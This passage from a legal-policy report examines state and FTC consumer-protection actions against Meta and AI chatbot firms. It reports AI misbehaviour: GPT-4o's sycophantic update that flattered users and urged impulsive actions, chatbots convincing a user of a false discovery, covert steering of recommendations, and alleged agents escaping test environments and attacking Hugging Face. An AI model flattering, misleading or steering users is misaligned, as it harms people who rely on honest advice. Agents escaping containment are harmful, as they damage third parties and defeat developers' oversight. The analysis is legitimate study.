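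The states also asked for disgorgement, an order to hand over the profits of wrongdoing. Their expert Carl Saba estimated, state by state, Meta's advertising profits from users who, as teenagers, averaged more than a given amount of time a day on its platforms, with thresholds from half an hour to five hours. This is aggregate proof, which doesn't rely on evidence about any individual teenager. Meta said that Saba had not shown that the teenagers would have used the platforms any less without the alleged misconduct. The judge left that question for trial. She noted in passing that in Minnesota, restitution, which returns money to consumers, requires a causal link between the conduct and consumers' harm, but disgorgement does not. A state may therefore find disgorgement easier to win than restitution.

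### What the states found in Meta's files

The lawsuit brought to light at least one alleged harm that no user or parent could have spotted. In January 2025 the states asked Meta to testify about training models on children's data. By October they were claiming that Meta kept training machine-learning and generative AI models on data from accounts it believed belonged to children under 13. Meta replied that it marked such data as off limits for business purposes. The judge found the evidence too mixed to decide the issue before trial.

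She also rejected Meta's argument that a four-year time limit applied to the COPPA claims, because such limits do not normally apply to a government enforcing public rights. The ruling matters for hidden harm, which may take more than four years to surface. The states said they had not known about Meta's internal practices when the alleged violations began.

Most of the strongest evidence came from Meta's research on its own users, so another company might conclude that it is safer not to do such research. A Meta employee had described a similar problem in a 2020 memo about underage accounts, writing that the legal risk of holding such knowledge "incentivizes not knowing". Under COPPA, deliberately avoiding a fact can count as knowing it. This rule offers less protection when a company never studies whether its product harms people, because it is hard to show that the company was avoiding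 a particular fact.

### How penalties reached $1.4 trillion

State consumer laws typically set a maximum penalty for each violation, so the total depends on how violations are counted. California's limit is $2,500, and a court can impose it without proof that anyone lost money. Suppose a company makes one misleading statement to five million teenage users. The maximum is $2,500 if the statement is a single violation, and $12.5 billion if each user counts separately. If each user counts once for every week of a year, it is $650 billion.

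In July 2026 Meta disclosed that the four states in the first trial (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) were seeking $1.4 trillion, close to its stock market value of around $1.5 trillion, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Says States Seek $1.4 Trillion in Penalties* (2026). The figure combined civil penalties with disgorgement. JURIST's *Meta says state AGs seek $1.4T over youth safety claims* (2026) attributes its size to per-violation penalties applied to tens of millions of users.

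Meta called the sum "untethered to any claimed violation". The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposed the demand, noted that it was more than 20 times what BP paid after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The court would have had wide discretion over the amount. In Fox 29's *States seek $1.4 trillion -- yes, trillion -- from Meta*, the law professor James Grimmelmann said the full sum was implausible because Meta did not have that much money and an award of that size would in effect have left the states owning the company.

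There is a reasonable case for penalties that far exceed any proven loss, because many hidden schemes are never discovered. In the Meta case, however, the multiplier came from the unit used to count violations, not from an estimate of how often such conduct goes undetected. A penalty calculated this way could be far too large or far too small, and a judge has little evidence to tell which.

New Mexico brought a separate case against Meta under the same kind of law. State investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual material and the approaches from adults that these accounts received. Enforcers can use this method without waiting for a complaint or a leak, and they could test a chatbot in much the same way. The jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading the public about safety. According to WRGA News, the penalty was $375 million, at the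 state's maximum of $5,000 per violation. That implies 75,000 violations. New Mexico then asked the court for another $953 million for a fund to support public education and behavioural health.

California has about 18 times as many people as New Mexico. At New Mexico's rate of violations per person, California would have roughly 1.4 million violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each would total about $3.5 billion. The two cases made different allegations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that $1.4 trillion was far more than anything a jury had awarded.

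### The trial and the settlement

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. An advisory jury sat with the judge, who would not have had to follow its findings. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profits ahead of safety in designing its products. Mosseri defended the company's record. On 26 August, before Zuckerberg had testified, the two sides announced a settlement, and the judge approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, many of which had not joined the federal lawsuit.

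The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes to the platforms, which provide most of the direct benefit to users. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a default block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. The states might not have won the feed requirement at trial, because Section 230 had narrowed their unfairness claim. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. This may be the most useful term for dealing with hidden harms, since it gives the states a regular source of information that doesn't depend on another leak.

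The payments have three parts, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Meta will pay the states and territories about $11.7 billion over ten years whatever happens. It will pay up to about $5 billion more if other social media companies accept comparable protections for teenagers and comparable payments. A further $459.3 million settles an older dispute over Cambridge Analytica, a company that used Facebook data to target political advertising.

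The second part gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Pennsylvania is guaranteed $493 million for the claims about teenagers and could receive as much as $705.2 million. A spokesman for its attorney general acknowledges that the state's new lawsuits against TikTok and Snap "have taken on added financial significance" (Hall, 2026, *Meta settlement brings questions about where and how to use the money*). This incentive could spread the protections across the industry, but it also means states will earn money from Meta by suing its rivals, which is slightly at odds with an attorney general's duty to judge each case on its merits.

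All the money goes to governments. California will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. The settlement earmarks a significant portion of that for preventing or treating harm to young people from social media, although the legislature and governor will decide the details. Pennsylvania's attorney general may use its share for any lawful purpose, including a suicide hotline and after-school programmes. New Jersey can use its payments for future consumer protection cases, according to Fox 5 New York's *Meta’s landmark $18 billion settlement*. That could help fund action on future hidden harms, but it does not help the people already harmed. Someone who was 17 and losing sleep over Instagram in 2021 is now 22, so the new time limits will not apply to her, and she will benefit from the money only if her state spends it on a service she uses.

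Earlier settlements give some reason for caution about how states will spend the money. Hall recounts that the 1998 tobacco settlement, worth an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, placed few restrictions on the states, and that some of the money reportedly paid for sprinkler heads on golf courses. The later opioid settlements listed permitted uses, but an investigation found that $61 million of that money went to law enforcement in 2024, some of it for cameras that read licence plates.

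Meta presented the deal as a partnership with the attorneys general to set a new industry standard, and urged TikTok and YouTube to follow. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), Clay Calvert calls the deal groundbreaking and says the total could be about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas. Florida, which had helped lead the original investigation, did not join. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*, 2026).

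The settlement looks weak as a punishment. The guaranteed payments, including those for Cambridge Analytica, average about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares were up about 1.5% by midday on the day of the announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* that the sum was "hardly a body blow", but also that some of the platform changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation. A win at trial might have brought in more money, but it would have faced years of appeals over Section 230 and over whether social media addiction exists. The settlement obliges Meta to change its platforms within months. If the new limits work, getting them sooner will probably help teenagers more than a larger payment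 to their states would.

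## State lawsuits over chatbot flattery and bad advice

States have begun suing chatbot companies under the kind of law that worked against Meta, and by early December 2026 at least eleven had sued OpenAI. Many of their allegations concern suicides and shootings, which are obvious harms, but two of their claims could also cover users who noticed nothing. One is that OpenAI hid how ChatGPT's flattery and human-like manner make people depend on it. The other is that ChatGPT offers medical, legal and accounting advice that is often wrong.

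### From a letter to lawsuits

On 9 December 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published, they called an output delusional if it is false or likely to mislead the user, including answers in which a chatbot poses as a living being. They traced part of the flattery to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn better ratings. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a developer who relies too heavily on ratings can unintentionally train a model to flatter users.

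The attorneys general warned that such outputs might already break state laws on deceptive practices, defective products and unlicensed mental health advice. They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. One was to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" exposed to potentially harmful outputs of this kind, and another was to count complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics. Notices would help with hidden harm because they reach people who would never complain, as the settlement emails to iPhone owners did. But the letter was not binding, and a company that doesn't look for harmful flattery won't know whom to notify.

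Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, in January 2026. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). The suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability. PPC Land reported that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and OpenAI's profits from the conduct. In late September, Florida also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models, according to Reuters.

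On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, that the attorneys general filed separately because they want local juries to try the cases. Separate suits also protect the states against a single bad ruling, though they could leave OpenAI with conflicting orders about how the same product should behave.

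Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Another 42 states, led by New York, are investigating the company, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits, so the rest of this section covers what the states allege and would have to prove.

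### Arizona's five counts

Arizona's complaint is the easiest to take apart, because it relies entirely on consumer protection law. Zweifel-Keegan lists its five counts:

1. OpenAI made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store ratings.
2. OpenAI hid its use of flattery and human-like behaviour to make users dependent.
3. OpenAI unfairly released a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
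4. OpenAI unfairly offers "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice.
5. OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid from consumers that AI agents had escaped from them and hacked other systems.

The claim about false statements is the most conventional. Arizona has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what was true, much as the states did with Meta's denials that it designed its products to be addictive. The claim about testing and age checks depends more on harm, and Arizona will probably support it with the cases of people who died or fell ill. Consumers could not have discovered the escaped agents on their own, but few lost anything by not knowing.

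As in the Meta case, the state does not have to show that any consumer was deceived. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act applies "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged", and each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. To get money back for consumers, the state must also show what OpenAI obtained from them through the deception.

### Flattery that nobody disclosed

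To prove deception by omission, Arizona must show that OpenAI left out a material fact when selling or advertising ChatGPT, and that it intended consumers to rely on the omission. Arizona alleges that OpenAI left out the fact that ChatGPT's flattery and human-like manner foster dependence. Florida makes a similar allegation and adds a motive. According to the Miami Herald's account of Florida's complaint, longer conversations give OpenAI more data and make users more likely to buy a subscription.

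Three kinds of evidence support the theory so far. Chat logs show what ChatGPT wrote to particular people. Whistleblowers can describe what managers knew and decided. According to The Decoder, for instance, Florida alleges that Altman cut short safety testing of the model GPT-4o, and that OpenAI devoted 1 to 2% of its computing power to safety after promising 20%. The company's own statements show what it told customers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries personal details from one conversation to the next, makes the chatbot "more helpful as you chat". Florida argues that the feature also reinforces what users have told ChatGPT and draws them in further.

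OpenAI can reply that the fact was not material, because many users enjoy a friendly chatbot and would have kept using it anyway. That may be true of someone who wants company, but it is much less plausible for someone who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan and gets one tilted towards praise.

Zweifel-Keegan calls the evidence limited, and it is especially limited for ordinary users, because the logs come mostly from people who found out that something was wrong, or from their families. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his private suit, Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for emails and other work for nearly two years before things changed without warning. The New York Times reported that ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a great mathematical discovery, and that he stopped believing this after asking Google's Gemini for a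 second opinion. The man with the hopeless business plan may have a similar log on his phone, but he has no reason to show it to a lawyer.

To show harm to users like him, Arizona would need a random sample of ordinary conversations, which only OpenAI can supply. It would need a workable definition of harmful flattery, because encouragement is often good advice for a nervous beginner. It would also need some evidence of what users did after the conversations, and of what similar users did when the model flattered them less.

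Arizona can win without any of this, but the likely result would then be a penalty paid to the state and a disclosure to users. Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment suggests that people often behave much the same when a chatbot comes with a warning. Changing the model itself would probably help more, and the states are asking for that too.

### Advice without a licence

Arizona's courts may look to federal law for guidance on unfairness. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Small losses can count as substantial injury when a very large number of people suffer them. The test should suit hidden harm well, because people cannot reasonably avoid an error they cannot detect.

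Florida's complaint contains much evidence of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and set prices for a family tamale business, and several of the company's posts encouraged people to use ChatGPT to manage their healthcare. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

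The evidence of error is weaker. Florida cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about world events. One can infer little from this about how often ChatGPT gets tax or medicine wrong. The state also cites bizarre claims from a review of 47,000 conversations, including one that powerful countries use adoption systems to experiment on children. These are alarming, but nobody can calculate an error rate from a handful of the worst examples.

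Arizona also has an argument based on the word "unlicensed". In their December letter, the attorneys general listed an Arizona statute among the laws against giving mental health advice without a licence. A state could establish that ChatGPT has no licence without checking any of its answers. It would be harder to show that software practises medicine or law when it answers a question. A medical textbook needs no licence, but ChatGPT, unlike a textbook, often tells a particular reader what to do about her symptoms.

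Private plaintiffs have brought similar claims. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another man's suit. Both men knew they had been ill and could connect the illness to their conversations with ChatGPT. Someone who overpays her taxes because of a chatbot's advice may not realize that she has lost money or that the advice was the cause.

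Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about a $200 tax credit. It wrongly tells 50,000 of them that they do not qualify, which costs them $10 million in total. It also alerts 100,000 others to a credit they would have missed, worth $20 million in total. The company will argue that the benefits outweigh the injury because its advice left the public $10 million better off.

The state's best answer is to define the practice more narrowly. It can object to the company's failure to check tax answers that it could easily have checked, rather than to the chatbot discussing tax at all. If an easy check would have caught half of the errors, the company caused $5 million of avoidable losses, however much it helped everybody else.

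Arizona would still have to prove how often ChatGPT is wrong on the questions people actually ask, how many users act on the answers, and what they would have done otherwise. This would be hard, but tax questions usually have right answers, and accountants could grade a sample of logged conversations. Experts would find it much harder to agree on how much praise a business plan deserved. Bad advice is therefore probably easier to prove than flattery when users noticed nothing, even though the flattery theory has received more attention.

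### Four days of excessive praise

A brief episode in 2025 is a good test of both theories. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a May 2025 post that the attorneys general cite in their letter, the company acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

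OpenAI released the update after it did well on the company's standard tests and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It later attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Customer satisfaction is usually a reasonable guide to quality, but here users liked the flattery, so their satisfaction was not evidence that the model worked properly.

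Many people noticed the flattery when it was ridiculous, often because they were testing for it. The flattery was harder to notice for someone who had a plausible plan and wanted to hear that it was good. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure covers the whole service, so it can only roughly indicate how many people used the faulty version, and it doesn't show how many made a bad decision because of it.

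A subscriber who paid $20 a month could have claimed four days' worth of the fee, or $2.67. Most users paid nothing. Someone who left his job with ChatGPT's encouragement might have lost far more, but he would have had to show that the earlier version would have dissuaded him, or at least not encouraged him. A class action would have faced this problem for every member, because each conversation was different.

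An attorney general would not have needed a claimant, but would still have struggled. To prove deception by omission, the state would have had to show that OpenAI meant consumers to rely on its silence, and the company seems not to have understood the fault until after the release. An unfairness claim does not require intent, but it does require substantial injury, and nobody had measured any. OpenAI's quick withdrawal and fairly frank explanation would also have made it an unattractive target. Probably no representative could have recovered much for anyone.

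Direct notice to users, which the attorneys general demanded, would have helped more than a lawsuit here. OpenAI could have messaged everyone who had used the faulty version and suggested that they reconsider any big decision they had discussed with it that week. This would have cost very little and required no proof of loss. Most of those users presumably never read a technical blog post about the fault.

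### Public nuisance and the escaped agents

California took a different approach when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Alongside a claim under its unfair competition law, it asks the court to make OpenAI end a public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property or the enjoyment of life, and that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Traditional examples include a blocked road or a factory's smoke. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable and that the defendant helped to cause it, but it does not have to name a victim or calculate anyone's losses.

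The suit concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. California alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards for its experiments and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

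Hugging Face is an identifiable victim and could sue for itself. California is also trying to protect everyone else who depends on a connected computer and might be hit next. It argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A nuisance claim fits the case better than a claim for damages because nobody can say in advance who the next victims would be.

The complaint is less encouraging about detection. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but California alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If that is right, even the attorney general of the most populous state could not readily get records about a widely publicized attack. An enforcer asking about slanted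 kettle recommendations could expect at least as much resistance.

Florida goes further, asking the court to find that the marketing and sale of ChatGPT are themselves a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a privacy group that supports applying consumer law to AI. Courts disagree about using nuisance law this way. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order for paint makers to pay for removing lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

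Many courts also insist that a public right is more than a large number of private ones. If a million people overpay for kettles, each has suffered a private loss, but a computer network that everybody uses is more like a road. On that view, California has the better claim, and nuisance law will do little for people who received bad advice one at a time. Even where a nuisance claim succeeds, the money goes towards removing the danger, not to the people already harmed.

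### What OpenAI says in reply

OpenAI has mostly answered the states in public statements so far. It says that ChatGPT is not responsible for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and only surfaced information already widely available online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Newsroom America predicts that OpenAI will also argue that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. These arguments about causation are serious answers to a claim for damages, because a person in crisis might have been harmed even without a chatbot, but they matter less where a state seeks a penalty for a misleading statement.

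Hidden harm strengthens the causation defence. After a shooting or a suicide, lawyers can examine one person's conversations and argue about what difference they made. If the state does not know who was harmed, it has to rely on aggregate proof, and OpenAI can propose other explanations for any pattern the state finds.

OpenAI is also likely to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as free speech. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but the ruling was provisional and came early in a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The defence seems strongest against Arizona's claim about unlicensed advice, which comes close to regulating what ChatGPT may say on a subject. It is weakest against the claim about OpenAI's marketing, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

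A chatbot company might also invoke Section 230, the liability shield that narrowed the states' case against Meta. Section 230 does not cover content that a company helped to create, which probably includes a chatbot's answers. The company could respond that it only rearranges other people's writing, but that argument seems weak when the complaint is about flattery addressed to one user.

A case against the gaming platform Roblox gives some idea of how state courts may treat such defences. Roblox's users create nearly all of its games, so it is closer than ChatGPT to the kind of service that Section 230 protects. Even so, an Iowa court let the state's deception claims and some of its unfairness claims proceed in May 2026, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Fight to Protect Iowa Children* (2026). Iowa alleges that Roblox misled parents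 about its safety tools. This kind of claim concerns the company's own statements, regardless of who made the games, and the same reasoning should help states that sue over OpenAI's promises.

### Children, adults and the cases that get attention

In these lawsuits, tragedies involving children may crowd out smaller harms to adults, because a jury will remember one child's death much more easily than a million people who each lost a few dollars. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, Florida illustrates the danger to minors with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

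The legal papers are broader than the headlines. Only two of the 16 demands in the December letter are solely about children, and the attorneys general wrote that sycophantic outputs had also harmed people with no prior vulnerability. Arizona's claims about flattery and professional advice apply to users of any age. Florida alleges that users have lost critical thinking skills. If this harm is real, it would be hidden, because people who reason less well may not be able to tell.

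A focus on children may lead to neglect of adults mainly in the remedies. When the eight states sued, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The main changes Meta agreed to were also for users under 18. State laws, too, give special treatment to minors or older people, but not to a 40-year-old who took bad tax advice. Montana's privacy statute restricts design features that prolong a minor's use of a service, and Iowa is seeking higher penalties for harm to older residents, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

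States can reasonably defend this choice, because a child's death matters more than overpaid taxes and an attorney general with a limited budget should start with the worst harm. A suit about a tragedy can also get a state internal records that reveal a less visible problem, as happened when states learned how Meta used children's data to train its models. But this helps adults only if the state also asks for records about them, and keeps asking after the company has offered better parental controls.

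### Collecting from a bankrupt company

Kentucky may have trouble collecting anything from Character.AI. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported, and in early December it said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. Kentucky's consumer law allows penalties of up to $2,000 per violation, so the maximum penalties for 16,000 violations would equal about the entire price, even before counting other creditors' claims.

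Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company. A state enforcing its consumer laws can usually continue, and may still win an order about the company's conduct or a judgment setting a penalty. But it has to wait with the other creditors to collect that penalty. In a liquidation, claims for people's actual losses generally rank with ordinary debts, and penalties rank behind both. A state that has not proved what anyone lost, because consumer law did not require it to, may therefore be among the last creditors paid.

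People who do not know that a chatbot harmed them do even worse, because they will not file a claim before the bankruptcy court's deadline. The evidence may also be lost. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general objected in November to a sale of users' chats. There are good reasons not to sell intimate conversations to the highest bidder, but these conversations are also the best record of whom the chatbots harmed. Before a court orders them deleted, it should consider letting an independent examiner study them.

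OpenAI is far richer, but the blog post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) raises the possibility that it could also end up in bankruptcy. The post counts around 80 injury and state lawsuits against the company, and notes that a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary used bankruptcy to manage claims over baby powder. This is speculation, but it gives the states a reason to seek changes to ChatGPT and notices to its users early, while the company can still provide them.

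## The US Federal Trade Commission and hidden steering of AI answers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a national law much like the state statutes behind the suits against OpenAI. It bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, so it helps them only if the FTC acts. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some secretly steered AI answers as deceptive, which could cover a case much like the invented kettle recommendation. The FTC has strong powers to find out how a company designs its models, but it is less able to get people their money back because a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its usual way of doing so.

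### Two tests that need no complaint

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company breaks the law if it makes a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their choices. The company's motive is irrelevant, so the FTC would not have to prove, as Arizona does, that OpenAI meant consumers to rely on what it left out.

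*Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) points out that the FTC does not have to show that a company deceived any particular consumer. It cites *FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, a 2006 appeals court decision about a harm that most victims had not noticed. The defendants mailed cheques, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Small print on the back said that anyone who cashed the cheque was agreeing to pay for internet access, and a monthly charge then appeared on the phone bills of those who did. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one. The defendants' records showed that fewer than 1% ever logged on, so most presumably did not know they had bought anything. The FTC won without a trial, mainly because the mailing was misleading on its face.

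The federal unfairness test, which Arizona's courts may borrow, also covers practices that are likely to injure consumers, so the FTC can act before anyone complains. It is still the harder test to meet, because the Commission has to weigh injuries against benefits and consider whether consumers could have protected themselves. Seven million dollars lost on kettles would probably count as a substantial injury, but the company might argue that the commissions pay for a free chatbot and that buyers were free to use a different one. But Sayyed (2026) argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the existence of alternatives is not enough if the practice is undisclosed and hard to detect.

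### Evidence before the claim

Since a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn remedy, the FTC has held that an objective claim about a product implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. Lawyers call this requirement substantiation. A seller who lacked that basis when making the claim has deceived customers, even if the claim later turns out to be true. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim, the cost of testing it and the harm if it is false.

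Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, and the company had trained the model only to classify academic writing. A teacher might think an essay equally likely to be a student's own work or a chatbot's before the tool flags it as AI-written. If the tool is right 98% of the time on both kinds of text, she should now be 98% sure that a chatbot wrote the essay. If it is right 53% of the time, she should be only 53% sure, so she has learned almost nothing and may accuse an innocent student.

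A teacher is unlikely to discover how often the tool is wrong by using it, because she doesn't know who wrote the essays. Workado could have found out by running it on a few hundred texts of known origin. Requiring a company to substantiate its claims makes it responsible for testing, which it can do cheaply, and means the FTC doesn't have to find a teacher who made a false accusation.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and that it had not hired any lawyers. The FTC did not need a measure of the chatbot's accuracy, because the lack of testing was itself the violation. A customer whose legal letter got no reply could hardly have proved that a real lawyer's letter would have worked.

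Both companies settled. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Workado paid nothing, but it had to email its customers about the settlement and keep evidence for any future accuracy claims. These are small cases, and the law behind them is not fully settled for AI. In March 2026, TechFreedom noted in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI appeared to have led to a decision on the merits.

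A company can also avoid the substantiation rule by promising nothing specific. The law treats obvious exaggeration as puffery, which reasonable people do not take literally, and Sayyed would count slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery. The rule also does little to prevent steering. A chatbot could score 98% on a fair test of factual accuracy and still recommend the $48 kettle every time, because every sentence in its recommendation could be true.

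### The proposed policy statement

On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would deal with steering directly. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025 as part of an effort to limit state regulation of AI. The commissioners voted 2–0 to request comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

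According to the draft, companies state or imply in their marketing that a system will "aim to produce the best output possible" within technical and resource limits, so consumers reasonably expect it to pursue their objectives. If a company secretly designs the system to pursue different ones, that claim is false and the company has probably deceived its users. The company can avoid this by disclosing its aims, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

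If courts accepted this theory, the FTC's substantiation requirement could also apply to steering. A company that implicitly claims to aim for the best answer for the user would need a reasonable basis for that claim, and might have to keep records of what it trained and instructed its models to do. The draft does not appear to include this point, but it seems to follow from the FTC's older rules.

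Most of the draft's examples are political, such as a developer that alters factual answers to correct "historical injustices" or one that changes outputs to avoid liability under Colorado's law on AI and discrimination. But the reasoning applies at least as well to a developer that secretly takes a commission for recommendations its chatbot presents as impartial advice. The FTC may not need a new theory for that case, because it has already addressed similar practices. It told search engines in 2002 and 2013 to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones, and in 2015 it issued a policy statement on advertisements disguised as something else.

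### What falls outside it

The draft covers steering by design but not hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces because of its technical limits. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the FTC believes these do not by themselves raise concerns under Section 5. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, calls this a sensible limit and wants to expand it. Companies cannot yet build a model that never makes mistakes, and a law that treated every mistake as deception would in effect ban chatbots.

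The exclusion nevertheless covers much bad advice. If a chatbot wrongly tells 50,000 people that they do not qualify for a tax credit, and nobody designed it to, the draft does not help them. The FTC could still bring a substantiation case if the company had advertised accurate tax answers, or an unfairness case if it had neglected an easy check. Without such a promise or an easy check, neither theory would be much use.

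Flattery is harder to classify. OpenAI made a design decision when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, but it seems not to have intended the excessive praise that followed. The draft's language about design and objectives suggests that the FTC would have a weak case for the first few days of that behavior. It would have a stronger case against a company that knew its model flattered people, kept it that way to sell subscriptions and continued to advertise honest feedback.

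The words about resource limits could also protect a company that quietly switches to a weaker model at busy times, because it could say that it was still giving the best answer its resources allowed. That defence would fail if the company had promised subscribers a particular model.

### What do consumers expect?

Sayyed supports the general aim of the draft but thinks the FTC has skipped the evidence its own 1983 statement requires. When an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement, the Commission is supposed to show, with surveys or similar evidence, that consumers understand it that way. The draft instead attributes one implied promise to a whole industry, based on slogans from several companies. It cites a figure that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows people rely on the answers, but not what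 they believe about how companies train the models.

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission by those two digital-rights groups and a third, EFF, adds that the companies make different promises. xAI markets its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure", so a customer could reasonably expect the two to behave differently.

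This criticism of the draft seems right, but the FTC could fill the gap at little cost by asking a few thousand users whether they think a chatbot's shopping advice depends on who pays its owner. Most would probably be surprised to learn of a secret commission. They would probably disagree more about whether a model should decline dangerous requests or correct for bias in its training data. Better evidence might therefore strengthen the case against commercial steering and weaken the political examples that dominate the draft.

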